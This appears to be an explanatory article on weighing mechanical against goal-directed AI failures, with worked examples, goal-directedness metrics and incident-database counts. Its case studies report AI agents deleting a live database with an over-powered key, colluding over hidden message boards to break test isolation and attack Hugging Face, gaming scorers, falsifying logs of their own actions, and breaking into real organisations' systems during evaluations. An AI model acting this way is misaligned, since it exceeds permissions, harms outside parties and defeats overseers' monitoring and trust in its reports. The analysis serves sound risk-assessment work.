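# Weighing mechanical failures against goal-directed failures in AI risk assessment

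## What are mechanical and goal-directed failures, and why weigh them against each other?

AI risk assessment means estimating how AI systems could cause harm, how likely and how large that harm is, and which precautions are worth funding. Companies do it before they release a product, and governments do it when they write rules. Much of the field sorts harms by their cause. A mechanical failure happens when something in the system breaks, drifts or becomes incoherent. A goal-directed failure happens when the system competently pursues an outcome that nobody wanted. Engineers have much more experience with mechanical failures, and an assessor with a fixed budget has to decide how much attention each kind deserves.

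Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a company runs a script every night that empties a folder of temporary files. An engineer renames some folders but forgets to update the path in the script, so that night it empties the folder that holds 40,000 customer records. In the second, the company asks an AI agent (a program that plans and takes actions on a computer with little supervision) to make a failing software test pass. The test checks that every customer record has a valid date of birth. Thousands of records have none, and repairing them would be slow. The agent deletes all 40,000 records, and the test passes because there are no invalid dates left.

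The company loses the same records either way. But if it had made them read-only beforehand, the script would have stopped with an error message, while the agent might well have tried something else, such as rewriting the test or running it on an empty copy of the database.

A *mechanical failure* is harm from error, breakdown or interaction that can be explained without saying the system was pursuing anything. A delete command and a wrong path fully explain the script's damage. A *goal-directed failure* is harm that follows from an AI system steering towards some outcome, including by finding new routes when the old one is blocked. The agent deleted the records to make the test pass, and would have edited the test if it could not delete them, so any explanation of its behaviour has to mention that goal.

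Researchers call the agent's trick *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a stated measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect more of it from agents than from chatbots. An agent takes a long series of actions and sees the result of each, so it has many chances to discover a shortcut.

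Mechanical failures happen in AI agents too. Suppose someone asks the same agent to tidy a disk, and it confuses two folders with similar names and deletes the customer records. Although the agent was pursuing a goal, the mix-up explains the loss. If the records had been locked, the agent would have had no reason to look for another way to destroy them. Harm from interactions between agents is also mechanical if it can be explained without reference to what the agents were pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how one agent's error can spread to others, and how agents built on the same underlying model may fail together.

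*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Assessors often infer it too quickly from damage. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. An assessor who finds forty thousand records missing therefore needs evidence about how the system behaved to determine which kind of failure occurred.

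### Agents, goals and consciousness

"AI agent" refers to a type of product, while goal-directedness is a pattern of behaviour in which a system reaches much the same outcome from different starting points and in spite of obstacles. One often occurs without the other. A chess program steers towards checkmate and finds another line of attack if its opponent closes one, but it isn't sold as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lapses of short-term working memory among the failures of agents, and these can be explained without assuming a goal.

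Experts disagree about whether AI systems have goals at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which a panel answered survey questions over several rounds, includes a risk category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One panellist objected that AI has no goals of its own and that such harm comes from the values people have built into a model. Another was willing to describe any AI that carries out harmful actions outside human intention as "pursuing a goal", even if the system only imitates language. One commenter held that when an AI system works through a checklist it wrote to complete a human's task, an item on that checklist is still an AI goal.

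Part of this disagreement is about where a goal comes from, and an assessor can leave that question open. The agent in the invented case got its goal from the company, and the records were still lost. The broad usage is harder to accept. If every harmful action that people did not intend counts as pursuing a goal, so does confusing two folders, and the label no longer helps anyone choose a safeguard.

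Neither kind of failure requires the system to be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that people confuse consciousness with intelligence, and that danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at. He quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which you read a program's code and work out that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious does not change your prediction. VanRullen does allow for indirect links, since a conscious machine might feel empathy and so be safer, or consciousness might be necessary for some advanced abilities. Those possibilities affect how dangerous future systems could become, but not whether a given loss came from a wrong path or from a gamed test.

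### How existing schemes draw the line

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out an early and influential scheme that groups both kinds of failure as "accidents", defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The objective may also be fine but the learning process flawed, for instance because the training data were poor.

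Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which is a goal-directed failure. If it is moved to a factory floor, it might apply habits that were safe only in an office, which is usually a mechanical failure. A borderline case is the robot knocking over a vase because going straight through is quicker. Breaking the vase doesn't help the robot, but the robot put the vase at risk by trying to finish quickly, and if that shortcut were blocked, it might take another and break something else.

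Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted the usual division into accidents and misuse but argued that it covers only the last step before the harm. Their example was an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a *structural* perspective, which covers the incentives and competition around a technology. The crash is still a mechanical failure on the definition used here, since nothing in the car was aiming for a collision, but they argued that better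 engineering alone may leave the cause of such a failure in place.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks into four categories: *misuse*, where a user directs the system to do harm; *misalignment*, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; *mistakes*, where the system causes such harm unknowingly; and *structural risks*, where harm arises among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

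Much depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason, meaning the reason is present somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system can't state it. Under this rule, a system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A model that rejects too many loan applications from a minority group is misaligned, because some part of the model responds to the applicant's group.

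The loan model shows why DeepMind's distinction cannot replace the one between mechanical and goal-directed failure. Shah and colleagues class the model as misaligned, but its failure is mechanical by the definition used here. A skewed pattern learned from data may fully explain its rejections, and if that pattern is corrected, the model will not search for another way to reject the same people. Shah and colleagues drew their boundaries to group risks that call for similar remedies, and they say that the areas overlap and leave some risks out.

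Other schemes divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups everyday unreliability and loss of control to AI systems under "malfunctions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as the main causes and treats accidents as an amplifier of all three, so many mechanical failures have no main heading of their own. Spending on "malfunctions" in one organisation is therefore not directly comparable with spending on "misalignment" in another.

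### Unintended harm and goalless harm

Most of these writers call a failure an accident if nobody meant it to happen. An accident can still be goal-directed, meaning that explaining it requires mentioning an outcome the system was steering towards. For example, the developer of the agent that emptied the database to pass its test would call the result an accident, but the mechanism was goal-directed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow for this combination by listing successful optimisation as a source of failure under the heading of accidental catastrophe, and they argue that catastrophe requires no hostility or explicit intention to do harm.

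Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, raised another objection to the word "accident", that it makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when developers had failed to take an obvious risk seriously. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people are often blamed for accidents, such as when a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a furniture shop. Rob Bensinger, another participant, defended the term as meaning only that the developers did not intend the result, and Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident.

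Byrnes and Bensinger seem right about ordinary English, and Krueger may be right about the impression the word leaves. But their whole exchange is about what people intended, foresaw or deserved blame for, and an assessor could settle all of that and still not know which safeguard would have helped. For example, a read-only setting permanently prevents the damage from the wrong path, but it blocks only one of several ways the test-gaming agent could cheat.

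The term "loss of control" can cause a similar confusion, because it sounds like a machine taking over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains any. For example, a series of entirely mechanical failures could cause a loss of control by leaving a city unable to supply itself with food.

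The comparison between mechanical and goal-directed failures leaves out deliberate human misuse, which is a separate source of harm. When a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital's network, the intention is the criminal's, and defenders can try to limit the criminal's access, weaken the motive or raise the chance of getting caught. Some misuse looks like a system failure. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its own user. Bensinger raised a harder case, in which a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI system and cannot make it obey. He would count the result as an accident because the person's intentions did not affect the outcome.

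### Risk portfolios

A *risk portfolio* is the full set of risks that an organisation or government manages from one limited budget, including misuse, fire and fraud. Mechanical and goal-directed failures have to be weighed against each other because the same people work on both. An engineer who spends a week looking for reward hacking can't spend that week testing backups.

Published advice on how to spend that week conflicts. Shah and colleagues, who focus on harms that would significantly damage humanity, leave mistakes out of scope. They argue that testing and other standard safety engineering can handle mistakes, and that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm that severe. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of how models' errors vary from one attempt to the next, recommends focusing more on unpredictable accidents, rather than defending only against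 coherent malicious behaviour.

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. The *expected loss* from a risk is the chance of each possible outcome multiplied by its loss, added up over all the outcomes. The *worst case* is the largest loss the assessor takes seriously, whatever its chance. The *marginal benefit* of spending is how much the next unit of money would reduce the expected loss. An invented company with three risks and $100,000 to spend shows how far these measures can diverge.

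| Risk | Frequency or chance per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year | Loss avoided per year by the next $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts with wrong file paths (mechanical) | 50 times | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Breakdown of the one AI model behind every product (mechanical) | 10% | $3 million | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Agent games a test and destroys data and backups (goal-directed) | 1% | $50 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |

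Wrong paths cost the most in expectation, but the company already checks for them, and more money would prevent only two further slips a year. The agent could do by far the most damage in the worst case. The best use of the next $100,000 is a second model supplier, which cuts the chance of a company-wide breakdown from 10% to 1%. That leaves only $30,000 of expected loss from a breakdown, so the following $100,000 does more good spent on monitoring agents, and the company needs to redo its ranking by marginal benefit after each round of spending.

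Expected loss already includes the worst case, but the worst case is also assessed separately because some losses are impossible to recover from. A company that goes bankrupt over a $50 million loss cannot make the money back in better years. Grey and Segerie apply the same reasoning to existential risks, those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, because nobody would get to learn from the mistake. They add that people disagree about how much attention these risks should get compared with harms already happening.

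The 1% is the weakest number in the table because the company can count its wrong paths but has never had the disaster. If the true chance is above 2%, the agent has the largest expected loss as well as the worst case. Above 2.7%, the first $100,000 is also best spent on monitoring the agent, assuming that monitoring still removes a fifth of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes loss of control, on a far larger scale, as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

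The table also assumes that each chance stays the same after the company pays for a defence. That is reasonable for a mistyped path, but an agent that looks for another route when it is blocked could make the defence less effective. Monitoring would then save less than the estimated $100,000 a year.

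## How can an assessor tell which kind of failure an incident was?

After an incident, an assessor usually has a log of what the system did and a list of the damage. This evidence is often consistent with either a mechanical or a goal-directed failure, because identifying a goal requires knowing what the system would have done in different circumstances. Tests for goal-directedness therefore compare the incident with variations on it, which the assessor can sometimes run but otherwise can only reason about.

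### Four tests

The most informative variation is to block the route the system took and see whether it reaches the same end another way. If the company in the invented cases locks its customer records, the script with the wrong path stops, while the test-gaming agent may edit the test. Psychologists measure motivation in a similar way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an anagram test in which some sets of letters form no word, and the time a person keeps trying indicates how goal-directed they are. Persistence alone isn't enough to show goal-directedness, though, because a script can retry a failed command every second for a week without trying anything else.

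An assessor can also change only the objective. Suppose the company asks the agent to list the faulty records instead of making the test pass. If the agent then stops deleting records, the deletions served the old objective. The script, by contrast, would empty the same folder whatever the company wanted.

Running the task many times shows whether the incident was a fluke. But the broken script also does the same damage every night, so recurrence only shows that the cause is stable. It points to a goal when different steps keep leading to the same end, as when an agent deletes the records in one run and rewrites the test in another. (Repeated runs can also measure how consistent a model's errors are, which is a separate question.)

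The remaining test is whether a goal or a fault better predicts what the system will do next. The wrong path predicts exactly which folder the script will empty. No single fault predicts everything the agent might try, but the goal of making the test pass predicts most of it.

### From the intentional stance to a number

This last test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. An assessor who adopts it doesn't have to decide whether a model "really" has goals, which the Delphi panellists were arguing about.

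*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone changes the delete command so that it copies files instead. A script that uses the command will run it anyway, while an agent that can see the change has a reason to do something else.

That definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and built one from Dennett's idea. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation goes like this:

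1. Name a decision and a possible goal. The decision is whether to go left or right, and the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from coin-flipping to perfect. For each level, choose the most random behaviour that still earns the right average score, so that the model assumes as little as possible.
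3. Pick the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese.
4. Score the prediction by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual move, then averaging. The result is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A perfect prediction would score 0.
5. Subtract the score for pure guessing, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

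MacDermott and colleagues score goal-directedness with a measure they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, entropy being a measure of randomness. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how likely a result is to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely an accident as always finding it.

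In one experiment, researchers placed a simulated agent on a small grid and made its target area larger. The agent's score for aiming at that target fell, even though it still behaved optimally, because success is weaker evidence of aim when many ways of behaving succeed. Similarly, a deleted database is weak evidence of what a system was pursuing, since one careless command can delete it, but a break-in that takes hundreds of connected steps is much stronger evidence.

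Nobody can calculate the measure from a log alone, because it requires running different behaviours in the same environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the assessor thinks to measure. An agent that pursues only a high test result may look aimless to an assessor tracking disk space. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low goal-directedness score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which doesn't rule one out.

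A high score can also mislead, because the measure compares a goal with random behaviour, not with a fault. If the assessor proposes "an empty customer folder" as the goal, the broken script gets the maximum score, since it empties that folder every time. The kind of change that Kenton and colleagues describe separates the script from an agent, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions could help to tell true goals from spurious ones.

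A language model may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by testing the agent's basic abilities before altering its surroundings. The researchers also examine the network's internal activity for signs of how the agent represents its surroundings and what it plans to do. They can then judge its actions against its own information, since an agent that walks into a wall because its map is wrong may still be heading for the exit.

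### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, destroyed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

The agent was doing a routine task when it had a problem with its login details. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched local files for another way to get access, found a digital key with broad powers, and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's system didn't require confirmation for the deletion, and the recent backups were in the same volume as the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS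 had chosen to use the agent on live infrastructure. Its staff didn't know how much the key could do.

The agent's search for a key looks goal-directed, because it found another route when its first was blocked. The deletion of the live data looks more like a mix-up, since it did nothing to complete the task and there is no sign that the agent would have looked for another way to delete the data if blocked. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that the agent acted "mistakenly" after misinterpreting its task. That describes the deletion well enough but omits how the agent got the key.

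However, the evidence is poor because it comes from a single run and partly from a written "confession" in which the agent said it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of such details because a chatbot had supplied some of them. A better test would be to rebuild the situation with dummy data, label the volume clearly as live, and run the task 50 times. If the agent nearly always stopped at the label, the mix-up explanation would hold. If it often deleted the volume anyway, the assessor would have to take the pursuit of the task much more seriously as an explanation.

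### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release.

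OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and offline. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and began to work together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. (Whether words like "swarm", which some of the agents used, suit such behaviour is a separate argument.)

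The blocked-route test gives a clear result here. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents that cheated were mostly those that could not make progress honestly. OpenAI's engineers had also wiped an earlier message board in early July when they rebuilt the service behind it, and by 8 July a new batch of agents had made another.

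The agents' goal is harder to determine. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This explanation predicts their behaviour better than the one reported by The Decoder, a news site, which was that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The real scorer made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

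Recurrence is limited evidence of which kind of failure occurred. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but they were reading each other's messages, so they don't count as 533 independent trials. Some agents refused to take part. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later ran a model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same exercises could fall more than a hundredfold.

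Several safeguards were missing or failed. The isolation relied on shared software with previously unknown flaws. Neither the protections on OpenAI's public products nor its monitoring of models' written reasoning covered these tests. OpenAI found that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had switched off protections to measure what the models could do. In late May, one team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled the early-July outage didn't understand what was happening, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

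This case also shows why an assessor should be careful with logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the examples they caught were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. They also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

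### The four Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and between July and September 2026 it reported four incidents. All began as exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test setup had left the connection open. Over seven runs, four models broke into real organisations' systems.

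In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic at first judged the three incidents it had found by July to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Under this explanation, the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this diagnosis in its September assessment, writing that its researchers had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

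By September the researchers had read the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, examined activity inside the models and run replays. In a replay, they cut a run at a chosen point, changed the information the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. Anthropic is less certain how to interpret replays than written reasoning, but replays don't depend on a model's account of itself. One set of replays started from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the original run, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

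If a false belief had caused the upload, correcting the belief should have prevented it. At the point where the model settled on its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the upload completely. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package, which is the behavior the blocked-route test checks for.

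Some of this may have a more mechanical explanation, which is that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. This tendency could explain why the model read the evidence so badly, but it doesn't explain the original run very well, because Mythos 5 spent more than 1,300 actions getting the package published and kept changing its methods as they failed.

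Replays of Claude Opus 4.7 had a different result. This model had failed to crack its practice target and then found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Further proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model continued to access its systems, which was 67% of replays compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Confusion about permission therefore explains much of the harm, as confusion between two folders did in the invented case, although the model almost never checked whether it had permission.

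The incident with an internal research model shows how misleading a single run can be. In July Anthropic took some comfort from the model having stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But in replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, however, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its practice target had gone offline. The model would keep attacking to finish its task, but it would also accept another way to finish.

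The evidence from inside the models was weaker. Some internal signals in Mythos 5 suggested doubts that did not appear in its written reasoning, but Anthropic regards those results as inconclusive on their own.

There was little outside the models to stop any of this. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards that come with its public models so that it could measure the tested models' full abilities. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until the review in July. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right, but the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos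 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Reward hacking has two causes

Reward hacking requires a measure of success that can be met without achieving its purpose, and a system that pursues the measure. For example, a software test that passes on an empty database does no harm until a system looks for a way to pass it. Reward hacking is the main case between mechanical and goal-directed failure, because the flaw in the measure is usually an ordinary error by whoever wrote it, while the search for the flaw is goal-directed.

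OpenAI says reward hacking was a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident. It gives a simpler example from the same investigation, in which an agent was asked to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

An assessor can repair the measure and run the task again. The flaw was the main problem if the agent then does the work honestly, but repairs alone will not be enough if it finds another flaw. The Hugging Face agents are a warning that this can happen, because just assuming a stricter scorer led them to cheat more elaborately. But many of their exercises were impossible to solve as intended, so they had no honest way to pass. Agents with solvable tasks might respond better to a stricter scorer.

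The two causes can also be months apart. A model in training earns rewards for completing tasks, and if some of those tasks are faulty, it can learn that cheating works. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training had reinforced it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic has not confirmed a root cause for its own.

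An assessor who looks only at what happened on the day of the incident will see a model pursuing a score and miss the broken training tasks that may have taught it to do so.

### Recording two causes

Most of these incidents would not have happened without both a mechanical fault and a model pursuing a goal. The clearest example is Anthropic's fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally knocked its own practice target offline, saw that the task was now impossible, and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to quit seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for the flag and broke into an outside organisation's machine. Neither "malfunction" nor "misaligned AI" fully describes this incident, because the first omits the break-in and the second omits the eight attempts to quit.

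The assessor can record the mechanical fault and the goal in separate fields rather than choosing one label, then ask of each whether the harm would still have happened without it. In their work on loss of control, Chin and colleagues similarly list breakdowns in sensing, deciding and acting separately from misaligned goals, and add a further heading for failures in how the parts of control interact. TechSpot likewise quotes Anthropic as blaming both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned".

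| Incident | Mechanical fault | Goal pursued | Would repairing the fault alone have prevented the harm? | Evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Apparent mix-up over which data the volume held; a key with excessive powers | Finishing a routine task | Probably | Weak: one run and the agent's own account |
| Hugging Face | Impossible exercises; flaws in shared software | A passing score | Doubtful for any single software flaw | Strong: about 1,300 transcripts, and a new message board after the repair |
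| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open internet connection | Capturing the flag | Yes, in this run | Fairly strong: replays with edited evidence |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open connection; mix-up between two company names | Capturing the flag | Yes | Fairly strong: replays with edited evidence |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Open connection; target offline; broken quit command | Capturing the flag, despite attempts to quit | Yes | Limited: a preliminary review |

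The fourth column is the most useful for deciding what to fix. Closing the internet connection would have ended the Anthropic incidents because the models used an existing opening. At OpenAI, engineers closed one opening and later agents found others, so more repairs of the same kind would have improved safety less than they seemed to.

If removing either the mechanical or the goal-directed cause would have prevented an incident, the assessor should count it under both headings. Calling it 60% mechanical and 40% goal-directed makes little sense. Because such incidents count twice, the two totals will add up to more than the number of incidents. Each entry also needs a date and room for correction, since Anthropic's first diagnosis lasted less than two months.

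## What do incident databases count, and what do they miss?

Few assessors will investigate enough incidents themselves to compare mechanical and goal-directed failures. If they use totals from a public database instead, the result depends heavily on which database they choose. In one of the best-known databases, the label closest to goal-directed failure covers less than 1% of incidents, while nearly every entry in another research group's catalogue would qualify as goal-directed because the group collected only failures of that kind.

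### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its creators modelled it on the transport sector's records of failures. Members of the public and subject experts submit reports, most of them news stories, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. Recent entries include scam adverts with faked celebrities and a case in which a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

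Nobody sorts these incidents into mechanical and goal-directed failures. The nearest substitute is a set of labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from many published sources. A language model reads the reports on an incident and chooses one label for each of several questions, including what mainly caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and what type of risk it was. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database displayed these labels for 988 incidents.

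| Question | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Main cause | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Type of risk | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| | – of these, lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| | – of these, all other subtypes together | 8 | 1% |

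"AI pursuing its own goals" is one of four subtypes that share the last eight incidents, so it has eight at most.

Most of the 416 incidents labeled "intentional" are not about an AI's own goals. The label applies when harm was the expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be a person's, so a fraudster's fake video counts. Counting only the intentional incidents with AI as the main cause doesn't isolate the AI's goals either. Humans and "other" are the main cause of only 289 incidents, so at least 127 of the intentional ones have AI as the main cause, yet no more than eight incidents can be about an AI's own goals. The classifier probably assigned "AI" to most of the 127 because a model generated the harmful content, and "intentional" because somebody wanted it to.

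"Unintentional" is also a poor stand-in for "mechanical", because a goal-directed failure can be an accident too. A person classifying incidents could justify either "intentional" or "unintentional" for the hypothetical agent that deleted records to pass a test.

The count of eight is weak evidence that goal-directed failures are rare. The classifier must choose a single subtype, so when an incident involves both a mechanical fault and a misdirected goal, like several in the previous section, only one is counted. The classifier also works from limited information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that submissions to public databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning. Anthropic changed the diagnosis of its own incidents only after rereading that reasoning and running replays. An agent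 that games a test can easily look like one that works poorly if a news story is the only source.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial of the classifier. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled ten incidents separately, then agreed on final labels. The researchers compared these with labels from eight language models. On cause and broad type of risk, several models matched the final labels at least as well as the reviewers' separate labels had matched each other. The reviewers had agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only two of the ten incidents came from the "AI system safety" group, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether a model can recognise an AI pursuing its own goals. MIT plans to run a larger trial and relabel the whole database.

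The July breakdown is also incomplete. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new incidents between May and July, which took the numbering to 1618. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, has since reached number 1697. If every number up to 1618 was in use, the breakdown already left out around 600 incidents in July.

MIT says its separate tracker covers every incident in the database. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share that someone caused intentionally rose. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and a large increase in fake videos lowers the share of everything else, even if breakdowns are also becoming more common. The falling share therefore doesn't prove that AI systems had become more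 reliable.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a much larger collection, which had about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Software builds each entry by grouping news articles about the same event. AI also generates the summary and the explanation of why the event qualifies.

The total covers both incidents and hazards. Under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues quote, an incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so some entries involve no harm.

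One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), covers a day in September when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed and thousands of people lost access. Another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a news story about more than 300 separate cases of AI systems escaping their users' control or ignoring instructions. Each adds one to the total, so an assessor who compared outages with disobedient agents by counting entries would give these two equal weight.

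### Catalogues of misbehaving agents

Some researchers have searched specifically for goal-directed behaviour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, maintains *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list began as part of a risk report covering February and March 2026 and has 44 entries.

Eighteen of the 44 incidents METR lists come from its own tests of what models can do. METR found more than 100 solutions in those tests that it judged to be cheating, and listed those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

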